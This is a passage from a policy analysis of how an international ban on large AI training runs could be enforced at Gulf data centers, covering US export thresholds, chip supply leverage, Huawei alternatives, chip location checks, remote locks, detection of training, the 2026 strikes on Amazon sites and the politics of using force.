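BIS cannot physically shut down a server in Riyadh. Its main punishment for an operator there would be to cut off future supplies, for instance by putting the company on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts access to American technology. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the United States may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The rule gives Washington a legal claim over installed chips, but its force in practice depends largely on whether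 the chips' owner wants to obtain more.

### Why 12 million TPP is too high for MIRI's limit

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the number format it uses. For an H100 working in 16-bit format:

TPP of one H100 = 990 × 16 = 15,840

Chips needed to reach the trigger = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second and would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the amount that requires a license and break the proposed ban about nine times a year.

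It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the trigger, because BIS scores each chip in the format that gives it the highest TPP. A GB300 can do about 15,000 trillion operations a second in a 4-bit format, for a score of about 60,000. About 200 of them, fewer than three racks, would reach the trigger of 12 million. But developers mostly train in more precise formats, and at the 16-bit speed used here, those 200 chips would need about 58 days to pass 10²⁴ FLOP.

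The trigger looks much stricter when compared with what training a frontier model requires. The same 758 H100s would need about 53 years to repeat the training of Grok 4, so a tenant that wanted to finish in one year would need about 53 times the trigger amount. BIS's trigger would therefore catch any attempt to train a frontier model in a useful time, even though it is too high for the limit in the MIRI draft. The bigger problem is which customers the rule covers.

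### Changing the rule from nationality to training size

Section 744.24 would not apply if Core42 used 35,000 of its own chips to train a banned model for the Emirati government, because no customer would have its headquarters in a restricted country. It also would not apply if a group of American researchers moved to Abu Dhabi, founded an Emirati company and rented those chips. But it would apply to a data center in Riyadh that rented 800 H100s to a Chinese retailer for answering customers' questions, although MIRI's draft would allow that work under monitoring.

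To enforce a ban, BIS would first have to apply the rule to every customer. That would be a large legal and administrative change, because a Gulf data center would have to report on Emirati, Saudi and American tenants as well as Chinese ones. It would also be a diplomatic change, because China would be leading the ban and its officials would be unlikely to accept a system that treated only Chinese companies as suspects.

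BIS would also have to account for how long chips run, because TPP measures how fast a group of chips can compute, while the ban limits the total computation in a training run. A tenant with 80 H100s would be well below the current trigger but could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year. To prevent that with a TPP trigger alone, BIS would need to lower the trigger to about 1.3 million TPP. Matching MIRI's registration threshold of 16 H100s would require lowering it to about 250,000.

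A low speed limit would catch much ordinary inference, so operators would also have to report what their tenants were doing. They could record how many chips each job used, for how long and how heavily, and group the records by tenant. Current checks mostly concern who owns the customer, and even a truthful answer does not show whether the customer is training a model.

BIS has written rules of this kind before. The November rule exempts computing that a company uses only to recommend products or content, so it already distinguishes between uses of the same chips. The AI Diffusion Rule went further by controlling exports of the weights of unpublished AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS never enforced that control and formally repealed it in November 2026, just as it extended its controls over rented chips. Under a ban, it would need to restore something similar, because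 a developer that moved to the Gulf would want to bring its existing models.

A data center could also argue that BIS has claimed a power over remote computing that it does not legally have. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have clearly given it this power, but Congress did not pass it. Congress would probably have to pass new laws to carry out a ban anyway and could settle the dispute then. It would also have to decide how readily BIS should grant licenses, since BIS promised in the November rule to consider each application on its merits.

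The existing rule already requires suppliers to ask data centers about their customers, count linked sites together and treat a refusal to answer as a warning. A ban could use all of these requirements. But as the rule stands, a supplier could comply fully with section 744.24 and still equip a banned training run.

### How much the hosts still need

The table estimates how many more chips the largest Gulf plans require, assuming about 500 GB300s per megawatt. Later chips will be faster and use more power, so the actual number of chips will probably be lower.

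| Plan | Capacity in place or close to it | Planned capacity | Chips still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 1 GW | About 400,000 |
| The whole UAE-US AI Campus | The same 200 MW | 5 GW | About 2.4 million |
| Humain's target for 2027 | Under 100 MW | 1.7 GW | About 800,000 |
| Humain's target for 2034 | Under 100 MW | More than 6 GW | About 3 million |

The UAE would need nearly five years to fill the rest of its campus, even if it received the 500,000 chips a year in the terms reported in May 2025. Humain would need more than twenty times the 35,000 chips that the United States approved in 2025 to meet its 2027 target. If the United States stopped deliveries now, both programs would reach only a small fraction of the size their governments have promised, and investors would be left with land, power plants and empty buildings.

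Withholding new chips gives suppliers strong leverage over a government that wants a large AI industry, but less over one that wants a single banned model. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months, while the first 6,000 chips of Humain's October order would need years. A cut-off today might prevent a frontier training run in Saudi Arabia if Humain has not already received most of its 35,000 chips. In the UAE, a cut-off would come too late once the first buildings were full of chips.

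Each shipment adds to the chips a host could use for banned training after suppliers cut it off, although it also gives the host more lawful business to lose. Supporters of supply leverage can reasonably argue that a large industry dependent on new chips is the best guarantee that a host will comply. But a government that cared more about one model than about the industry could still break the ban with the chips it already had.

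Smuggling could offset part of a shortage. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At the 2025 price of an H100, that sum would buy about 380,000 of them. To illustrate the scale, if a tenth of such a supply leaked to a host, the host could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about a year. Nobody has shown that smugglers have moved that many chips, but a cut-off that stopped 90% of shipments might not be enough to prevent a training run of that size.

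### Could Huawei replace Nvidia?

A host that lost American chips would probably turn to Huawei first. Huawei Cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, so it already has staff and customers there. G42, by contrast, gave up its Huawei ties to win American trust. Huawei has also been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

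Huawei's main problem is producing enough chips. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He said Huawei would sell only limited volumes to a few countries with particularly strong demand. Huawei had recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60%, which suggests the shortage is real.

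Huawei's chips are scarce because of the same supply chain that gives Washington its leverage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), they are made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which has to work without EUV machines and gets far fewer usable chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. US controls also keep Chinese companies from buying the latest memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei now designs its own memory but has said little about how much it can make. Other Chinese chip designers face similar limits, so a host could not easily avoid the shortage by buying from them instead.

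Huawei could not fill the Gulf's planned data centers even if it sold nothing at home. It was aiming to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Each can do about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as an H100. The full 2026 target would equal about 375,000 H100s or 150,000 GB300s, less than a third of the UAE's reported annual quota of American chips.

It could still equip one banned training run. Matching 35,000 GB300s would take about 175,000 Ascend 950 chips, a little under a quarter of the 2026 target. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a single site in Inner Mongolia, so an order of that size is clearly possible. Beijing would have to take the chips from its own developers, and would do so only for an important political reason. The next version, the Ascend 960DT, is due in early 2027 and should be twice as fast, which would halve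 the number needed.

Huawei's chips also use more electricity for the same work. This makes them unattractive to a customer who can buy from Nvidia, but it would matter less to a Gulf state with plenty of gas and no other supplier.

It is less certain whether these chips are good enough for frontier training. The leading Chinese laboratories still do most of their training on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run finished models, according to The Straits Times. In September, Huawei (2026) said its large training systems based on the 950DT were still being tested. Xu expects many Chinese developers to begin training on them in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. He has an interest in saying so, but his customers will soon find out whether the systems work.

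Huawei's chips are powerful enough to exceed the numerical limit. In April 2025 the company announced that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion adjustable numbers, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 older Ascend chips. By the same rule of six operations per number for each token, that is about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft but only about a fiftieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. A host with Huawei chips could therefore violate the ban now, but trying to train a frontier model on them would be a larger technical risk.

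Buying Huawei's chips would also carry a legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A Gulf company that bought them might lose any remaining access to Nvidia chips. So as long as American chips are available, an offer from Huawei is more useful to a Gulf government as a bargaining tool than as a replacement.

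Designing a chip at home and paying TSMC to make it would be even slower. The November rule requires a license for many advanced AI chips if BIS has not cleared the designer. Holland & Knight says that designers outside certain allied country groups and Taiwan cannot qualify for one of the two forms of clearance. Saudi designers are outside those groups, but an Emirati designer might be eligible because the UAE has been promoted to A:5. Even an eligible designer would need years to develop a competitive chip, and TSMC would still have to make it.

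Whether Huawei would supply chips to a host country depends above all on China. If the United States led a ban without China, Beijing could equip a friendly host and might want to, though it would have less reason to export the chips because it could use them for its own training. The danger would grow after 2027 as production expands. SMIC aims to raise its output of advanced wafers fivefold over two years, and even half of that increase could leave Huawei with chips to export.

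If China joined, as in the main case, it would have to stop Huawei from supplying non-parties, and the Gulf states would have no other large source of AI chips. China still wants American chips, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to apply for permission to sell China Nvidia's older H200. If China broke the ban to supply a Gulf host, it would put that trade at risk. It would also have to hide the sale from American inspectors, who would have China's chip register under the MIRI draft, and a missing shipment of 175,000 chips would be very hard to explain.

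## Detecting and stopping banned training on chips already installed

If a host's chip supply were cut off, the chips it already had would keep working until they broke, which takes a long time for AI chips.

The best-known public figures come from Meta, which described how it trained its Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the company counted 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in the chips' memory. If each of these faults had destroyed a chip for good, the yearly loss would have been:

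(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

At that rate, about three quarters of the chips would still work after three years, and half would still work after about seven. A host that began with 35,000 GB300s would have roughly 26,000 left after three years. It would then need 220 days instead of 165 to repeat the training of Grok 4.

Meta's permanent losses were probably well below 9%, because technicians can clear many faults by resetting the machine. They can also use parts from dead servers to repair others. But these figures are from 2024 and cover an older chip, the H100. A GB300 draws about twice as much power and might fail at a different rate. The pumps, switches and power supplies around it also wear out.

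Companies usually replace AI chips before they fail, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A ban would weaken that reason. If nobody else trained more advanced models, a five-year-old chip would be as useful for matching the best existing ones as when it was new. Better training methods could also make up for broken chips. If a host's researchers cut the computation needed to train a given model by 9% a year, that would fully offset the chip failures. The industry has recently been cutting it by about two thirds a year.

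Anyone who wanted to stop a training run the size of Grok 4's would have to act within 165 days if the host used 35,000 chips, or within 58 days if it used the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

### If the American companies left

An American company operating the machines could stop a banned run faster than anyone except the host government. It could cancel the job, lock the accounts, erase its own models and send its engineers home. The US government could order this overnight, as it did when it made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, and the company could do most of it remotely within hours.

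Washington's quickest way to stop a training run at Stargate UAE depends on having an American operator in the building, which is less certain than the 2025 plans suggested. In September 2026 OpenAI still had not signed a lease there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. If OpenAI never comes, G42 might run the first buildings itself or for another tenant, and Washington would lose that option. Humain's cloud and Core42 have no American operator to withdraw.

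Even where the Americans left, the building and the chips would stay. Someone with physical possession of a server can usually wipe it and install new software, and G42's subsidiaries employ people who know how. Nobody has taken over a site with 100,000 AI chips from a hostile former operator, so any estimate of the delay is a guess, but two months seems plausible for a competent team. That would double the time the parties had to respond at Stargate UAE.

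### Software, spare parts and engineers

Nvidia and the companies that build its servers could also stop providing updates, repairs and advice. The host would feel this only gradually, because software already on the machines would continue to run, and PyTorch, the program most developers use to train models, is free to anyone. The host would have more trouble with systems that an American company manages from abroad. EnterpriseAM notes that much of the software on Gulf machines comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. The host would have to replace some of it before starting a large training run.

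Russia's airlines are a useful comparison. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, foreign leasing companies demanded the return of several hundred airliners. Russia kept most of them, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical help. The airlines still kept many of the planes flying for years by taking parts from others and buying more through third countries. They did this despite the risk that poor maintenance would cause a fatal crash, whereas the operator of a badly maintained AI chip risks only some lost computing time.

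Data centers need much less help from their suppliers than chip factories do. Chip factories rely on the manufacturer's staff to keep their lithography machines working, and Congress has considered using this dependence against China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that an earlier version of the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, would have blocked companies such as ASML from servicing some machines already in China. The current version would let them do so with US permission. Without supplier help, a data center with 35,000 chips might be down to 30,000 working chips sooner than Meta's figures suggest, but the host could still finish a six-month training run.

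### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would let outsiders follow chips without relying on the operator. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

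Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Abu Dhabi to Beijing, about 6,000 kilometres away, would need at least 60 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi. The owner could make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem closer.

Verifying a chip's location needs no new hardware. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page that supports such checks, puts their accuracy at about 50 miles.

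Location checks are designed to catch smugglers, but a host state could misuse chips without moving them. If the Emirati government used 35,000 chips in Abu Dhabi for banned training, the checks would correctly place all of them in Abu Dhabi. The Action Fund itself stresses, to reassure customers, that the checks cannot show what a chip is computing. With an accuracy of 50 miles, they also could not show that someone had moved two racks across the city. They would be more useful for detecting that part of a declared cluster had gone to another region or had stopped responding. The checks can't locate a chip that someone has unplugged from the internet, but inspectors would know which chips to ask about.

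Nvidia already has a tool that can do some of this. In December 2025 it confirmed it had built software that estimates which country a chip is in, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. The customer installs the software, and Nvidia's servers can then read data from the chip but cannot send commands back. It was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026, facing a scandal over chips that had ended up in China, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use it. The tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

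The new requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. It seems to cover Core42 and Humain's cloud, but probably not an Emirati ministry or military unit that bought chips for its own use. Nvidia has not disclosed what it would do to a customer that refused, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could presumably stop selling to that customer, but the effect of that threat would depend on how much the host wants new chips.

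### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make some of these checks a legal requirement. According to Eastland, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the measure is likely to become law, but it had not yet done so as of early December.

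A June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips going abroad. The mechanism could be location checks by signal, regular on-site audits, or statements from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. This record might be the most valuable part of the law for an AI ban, because inspectors would otherwise have to start their own register from old sales documents.

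The law would be harder to use against a host government. The June text addresses chips illegally diverted to "destinations of concern", so it wouldn't cover a lawful buyer in Riyadh that switched its own chips to banned training. The security requirement also appears to apply to future exports and transfers, although a separate clause would let Commerce verify the location of chips already abroad. If the bill became law in December, the final rule might not arrive until late 2027.

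Chip companies resisted the idea for more than a year. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). He said they never put this in writing.

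### A remote lock

Even an accurate location check can't stop a chip from running. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch or other feature that would let anyone disable them remotely. If that is true, the US government couldn't remotely switch off the chips now in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh.

The Chip Security Act would not change this. Under the June text, nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that would limit what a chip can do, and the department's other powers stay as they were. This is weaker than the ban on kill switches that the Action Fund describes. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the original bill postponed more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until after a feasibility study.

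Foster wants to go much further. He plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. For now this is one congressman's proposal, and the details are open. In one simple version, the chip's internal software would run only with a digitally signed permit that expired after a set time. If the licensing office stopped renewing permits, the chips would stop working when their current permits expired.

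With 30-day permits, a host that lost its license would not have time to repeat the training of Grok 4 on 35,000 chips, or even on the 100,000 planned for the first part of Stargate UAE. The full one-gigawatt site could do it in less than two weeks, so permits would have to get shorter as sites grew.

Such locks would mostly have to come with new chips. Nvidia might be able to add one to some existing chip models with a software update, but a government preparing to break the ban could refuse to install it. If the first locked chips reached the Gulf in 2029, the chips already there would remain unlocked until they wore out. A state with a good hardware laboratory would also have years to look for a way around the lock.

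Security experts object that whoever stole the licensing office's keys could shut down hospitals, banks and military systems in dozens of countries at once. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia's argument doesn't quite fit Foster's plan, because a published licensing system would not be secret, but its keys could still be stolen. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises similar concerns even about location checks.

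Besides hackers, buyers may worry about which government controls the lock. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Gulf governments that worry about losing access to American models would be unlikely to welcome chips that Washington could turn off. Buyers could accept a lock more easily under a ban if the United States had to put the same lock on its own chips and neither Washington nor Beijing could use it alone.

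### Seeing a banned run

Outsiders would find a flagship site almost immediately. It fills several large buildings and needs its own power lines and cooling equipment, all of which commercial satellites can photograph. A two-rack cluster looks like any other server room from outside:

| | 100,000 GB300s at a flagship site | 144 GB300s in two racks |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 200 MW | About 0.28 MW |
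| Satellite images | Large halls, cooling equipment, power lines | Nothing unusual |
| Purchase records | Very hard to hide | Easy to miss unless someone tracks every rack |
| People who would know | Probably hundreds | A handful |

The small cluster would be hard to find and could exceed the draft's limit in 80 days, but it would need 110 years to match Grok 4. A host could try to train faster and stay hidden by spreading 35,000 chips over about 240 rooms with two racks each. But slow links between the rooms would lengthen the run, and the host would have to keep all 240 sites secret.

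Inspectors who find a large data center still know very little about what it is doing. During training, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with them, but its average stays high day and night. Power use during inference follows user demand, which falls when most users are asleep. Electricity records can reveal this difference, but operators can hide it with batteries or by giving idle chips pointless work. They might also use half of a site's chips for a chatbot and the other half for training.

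Scher and colleagues therefore want to combine supply-chain records, compulsory declarations, intelligence work, power use, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors on site could also check the machines' records. An operator could falsify those too, but to avoid detection they would have to match the electricity bill, the network traffic and what the staff said. A cooperative host could allow all this within weeks and stop a tenant's banned run within minutes of finding it, but a hostile host would refuse entry, and the parties would have to judge compliance from outside.

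Whistleblowers might be especially useful in the Gulf, where foreigners do much of the skilled work. Nearly nine tenths of UAE residents come from other countries. An engineer who saw banned training in Abu Dhabi could go home to London or Bangalore and report it. But while he stayed, he would have good reason to keep quiet, because his residence permit depends on his employer.

Purchase records are not fully reliable because chips can be smuggled. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and companies in Southeast Asia. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. It campaigns for tighter controls, so the figure it chose may be high, but even a quarter of that would be 35,000 chips. Grunewald told Transformer that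 a single smuggled shipment can reach 10,000 chips. These chips would be older and slower than GB300s, and to be useful for frontier training they would have to be gathered at a site with enough power, where satellites and electricity meters might reveal them.

### The March 2026 strikes

If a host ignored every other form of pressure, the parties could attack the data center. There was little experience of such attacks until Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the early hours of 1 March 2026. Drones hit two data centers in the UAE directly, and one struck close to another in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli campaign against it. At the time, Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) left open whether Iran had targeted Amazon deliberately. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later said they had struck an Amazon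 site in Bahrain because it helped American military intelligence, according to EnterpriseAM.

Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in places, water damage from the fire-fighting systems. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each region into zones with separate data centers so that one can take over when another fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, and the whole region went offline. The outages disrupted some banks, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

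In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that nobody had independently confirmed this.

On 15 September, Amazon gave up on recovering the data left in Bahrain and any data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

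A few drones can therefore shut down a data center for more than six months, longer than a run the size of Grok 4's would take on 35,000 chips. They don't need to hit every server, since chips can't run without power and cooling. But Amazon has not said how many processors it lost. A government could move undamaged chips to another building, and would work harder at this than Amazon if it couldn't buy replacements.

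Work can easily survive an attack. Amazon's customers restored copies of theirs in other countries, and a developer could do the same with the saved copies of a half-trained model. The developer would still lose its largest computer, though, and could not continue training without another of similar size. Bombing the site after training was complete would achieve much less, because the model could be on a disk in another country.

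Future sites may be harder to hit if the UAE goes ahead with underground buildings or adds drone defenses. Security consultants say advanced protection can cost up to 5% of a data center's construction budget, according to EnterpriseAM. A buried data center would still need electricity and a way to get rid of heat.

### Force as a last resort

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the bluntest case for force in a 2023 Time article, writing that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The MIRI draft uses more diplomatic language, but it would also let the parties disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions failed. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, destroying a building to prevent one would do far less harm. A credible threat might also make an attack unnecessary, because a host that expected to lose $10 billion worth of chips would have little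 reason to start a banned training run.

Supporters can also argue that force would work better against chips than it has against nuclear programs. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into enriching uranium in secret. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. A Gulf host would be more like Syria in that it could not make the key equipment itself. If suppliers had already cut it off, it could not replace the chips it lost.

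Cyber sabotage would be less drastic. Around 2010 the Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by making them spin at harmful speeds. An attacker who got into a training cluster might corrupt the data or make the run fail repeatedly, without killing anyone or admitting responsibility. However, Iran replaced its centrifuges fairly quickly, and a host would restart its training from a saved copy once it found the intruder. The sabotage could delay training by weeks or perhaps months.

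Bombing a data center would be very hard to justify legally without the UN Security Council's authorization. The UN Charter otherwise allows states to use force only in self-defense against an armed attack, and a training run isn't one. The Council, with American support, unanimously condemned the bombing of Osirak. A ban led by the United States and China would have the backing of two of the Council's five veto-holding members, so authorization would be possible if Britain, France and Russia agreed or abstained. But negotiating it could take much of the 58 days.

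An attack on a Gulf state could also start a larger war. Saudi Arabia has a defense pact with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, and the United States has troops in several Gulf countries. US companies would have employees in or near many of the data centers. A warning would let people leave, but it would also give the host time to move its chips and copy the model.

Many of the victims would have nothing to do with the banned run. The same data center could also be serving banks, hospitals and government offices, and Amazon's experience shows that some of their data might be permanently lost. Because the region relies on desalinated water and air conditioning, damage to the electricity supply could harm people far from the data center.

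The attackers might also be wrong about what the data center was doing. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan, which the US government believed was helping to make nerve gas. The factory produced a large share of the country's medicines, and the United States never published convincing evidence that it had made anything else. A data center would be similarly hard to judge from outside, because a busy inference site can closely resemble a training site. Before using force, the parties would need evidence from inside the building, such as the machines' records or testimony from staff.

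## Whether the United States would use its leverage, and on what terms the Gulf would join

Bombing a data center would be a last resort, and the parties would probably begin by threatening to cut off the host's supply of chips. The United States could cut off the supply within days, but it would lose sales, investment and perhaps the use of air bases. A host that expected the United States not to accept these losses could ignore the threat.

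The host must also believe that it will keep getting chips if it obeys, because a government that expects to lose them either way has no reason to give in. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat only works alongside a promise not to punish someone who complies.

### How a supplier turns trade into pressure

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where this kind of power comes from. International networks tend to run through a few hubs, because it is cheaper or more useful to connect to the same ones as everyone else. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012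 SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks under American and European pressure, and Iran found it much harder to collect money for its oil.

A government also needs agencies and laws that let it use a hub. The US Treasury has an office that can penalize foreign banks. The European Union has no equivalent, so it could control SWIFT only when all its members agreed. On the internet, the United States could read much of the world's traffic but had no institution for cutting other countries off.

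With Gulf data centers, Washington is in roughly the opposite position. It can easily stop shipments of new chips, but it can see little of what the installed ones are doing, even with the November 2026 rule on remote access. It could therefore find it harder to know when to punish a host than to carry out the punishment.

Farrell and Newman also warn that using a hub as a weapon encourages others to build a way around it. When the United States cut off the Chinese company ZTE in 2018, Beijing began a major review of its dependence on foreign chips. They consider it more dangerous that allies might leave, because some could build real alternatives. No Gulf state could build a rival to Nvidia, and if China had joined the ban, Gulf states could not turn to Huawei either. A joint ban would therefore let the United States use its control over chips with much less fear of losing it.

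### What the Gulf could threaten in return

In 2025, China used its own chokepoint to win concessions from the United States. *The Weaponized World Economy* (Farrell and Newman, Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes how Chinese limits on rare-earth minerals were crippling the American car industry. To get the limits eased, Washington let American companies sell chip design software in China again and allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip there.

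The Gulf states have nothing so hard to replace. Farrell and Newman argue that the world oil market has too many suppliers for anyone to control it from a single point. If Saudi Arabia refused to sell to Americans, they would buy from someone else. Saudi Arabia could still cut production and raise the price for everybody, which American presidents fear. In October 2022, a few weeks before congressional elections, a group of oil producers led by Saudi Arabia and Russia cut its output target by two million barrels a day. President Biden promised "consequences", but none of any substance followed.

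Threatening to withhold its promised investment would give the UAE less leverage than the size of the pledge suggests. In 2025 the government promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's annual GDP. Some of the money would probably have gone to the United States anyway, and some may never arrive. Money already invested there gives Washington leverage over the investor, because the US government can freeze foreign assets. The United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

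Gulf funds also own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In February 2026 Abu Dhabi's MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. According to EnterpriseAM, no Gulf investor holds 5% of Anthropic, the level at which the company would have had to name it in its October stock market filing. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expect, a stake just under that level would be worth about $75 billion. An investor with that stake might get a hearing from the company, but a minority shareholder can't make a company defy an export order. Under a ban, the companies would also need less new capital, because they would no longer be paying for ever larger training runs.

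Military bases are harder to replace. Al Udeid in Qatar has long been the largest American base in the Middle East, and American aircraft also use Al Dhafra near Abu Dhabi. Turkey once successfully used the American presence at bases on its soil against an American embargo. Congress had stopped arms sales to Turkey, over President Ford's objections, after Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 with American weapons. In July 1975 Turkey shut down most American activity at the bases, including listening posts that monitored Soviet missile tests. Congress eased the embargo within months and ended it in 1978, although Turkey kept troops in Cyprus and still has them there.

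Turkey's example may offer a Gulf ruler limited encouragement, because Turkey was not under missile attack at the time. A Gulf government that sent American forces away would lose part of its air defense against Iran. It could more plausibly cause smaller difficulties, such as delaying flight permissions, until Washington became more flexible about chips.

### Reasons to expect Washington to hold back

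In July 2026 the Commerce Department gave the UAE easier access to American chips, and the war with Iran seems to have been an important reason. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that the Emiratis had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, shot down hundreds of missiles and helped to keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. They had wanted better access since the Biden years. Once the war began, they went directly to the White House and pointed out that India had received trade benefits after becoming a major defense partner.

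The department's public explanation was that the UAE had committed to preventing the misuse of American technology. Both explanations may be true. But if Washington rewards a wartime partner with chips, the partner may expect Washington to overlook a violation for the same reason. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the Journal that the UAE's help in the war did not show it could keep a data center secure.

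Some members of Congress suspect a private motive. On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, an Abu Dhabi company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. G42, which Tahnoon controls, won its first large chip approval ten months later. Trump has reported $263 million in income from the sale.

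The White House denies any conflict of interest. A World Liberty spokesman called claims of a link to chip policy "100% false", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that he had not discussed Emirati chips with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. The administration had commercial and military reasons to grant the approvals, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the investment influenced them.

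The investment could still weaken an American threat if Emirati officials believed it protected them. But any such protection would depend on the Trump family's hold on power. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and since he opposes any rule that would restrain AI, a ban is more likely to come from a successor with no obligation to Sheikh Tahnoon.

### Reasons to expect it to act

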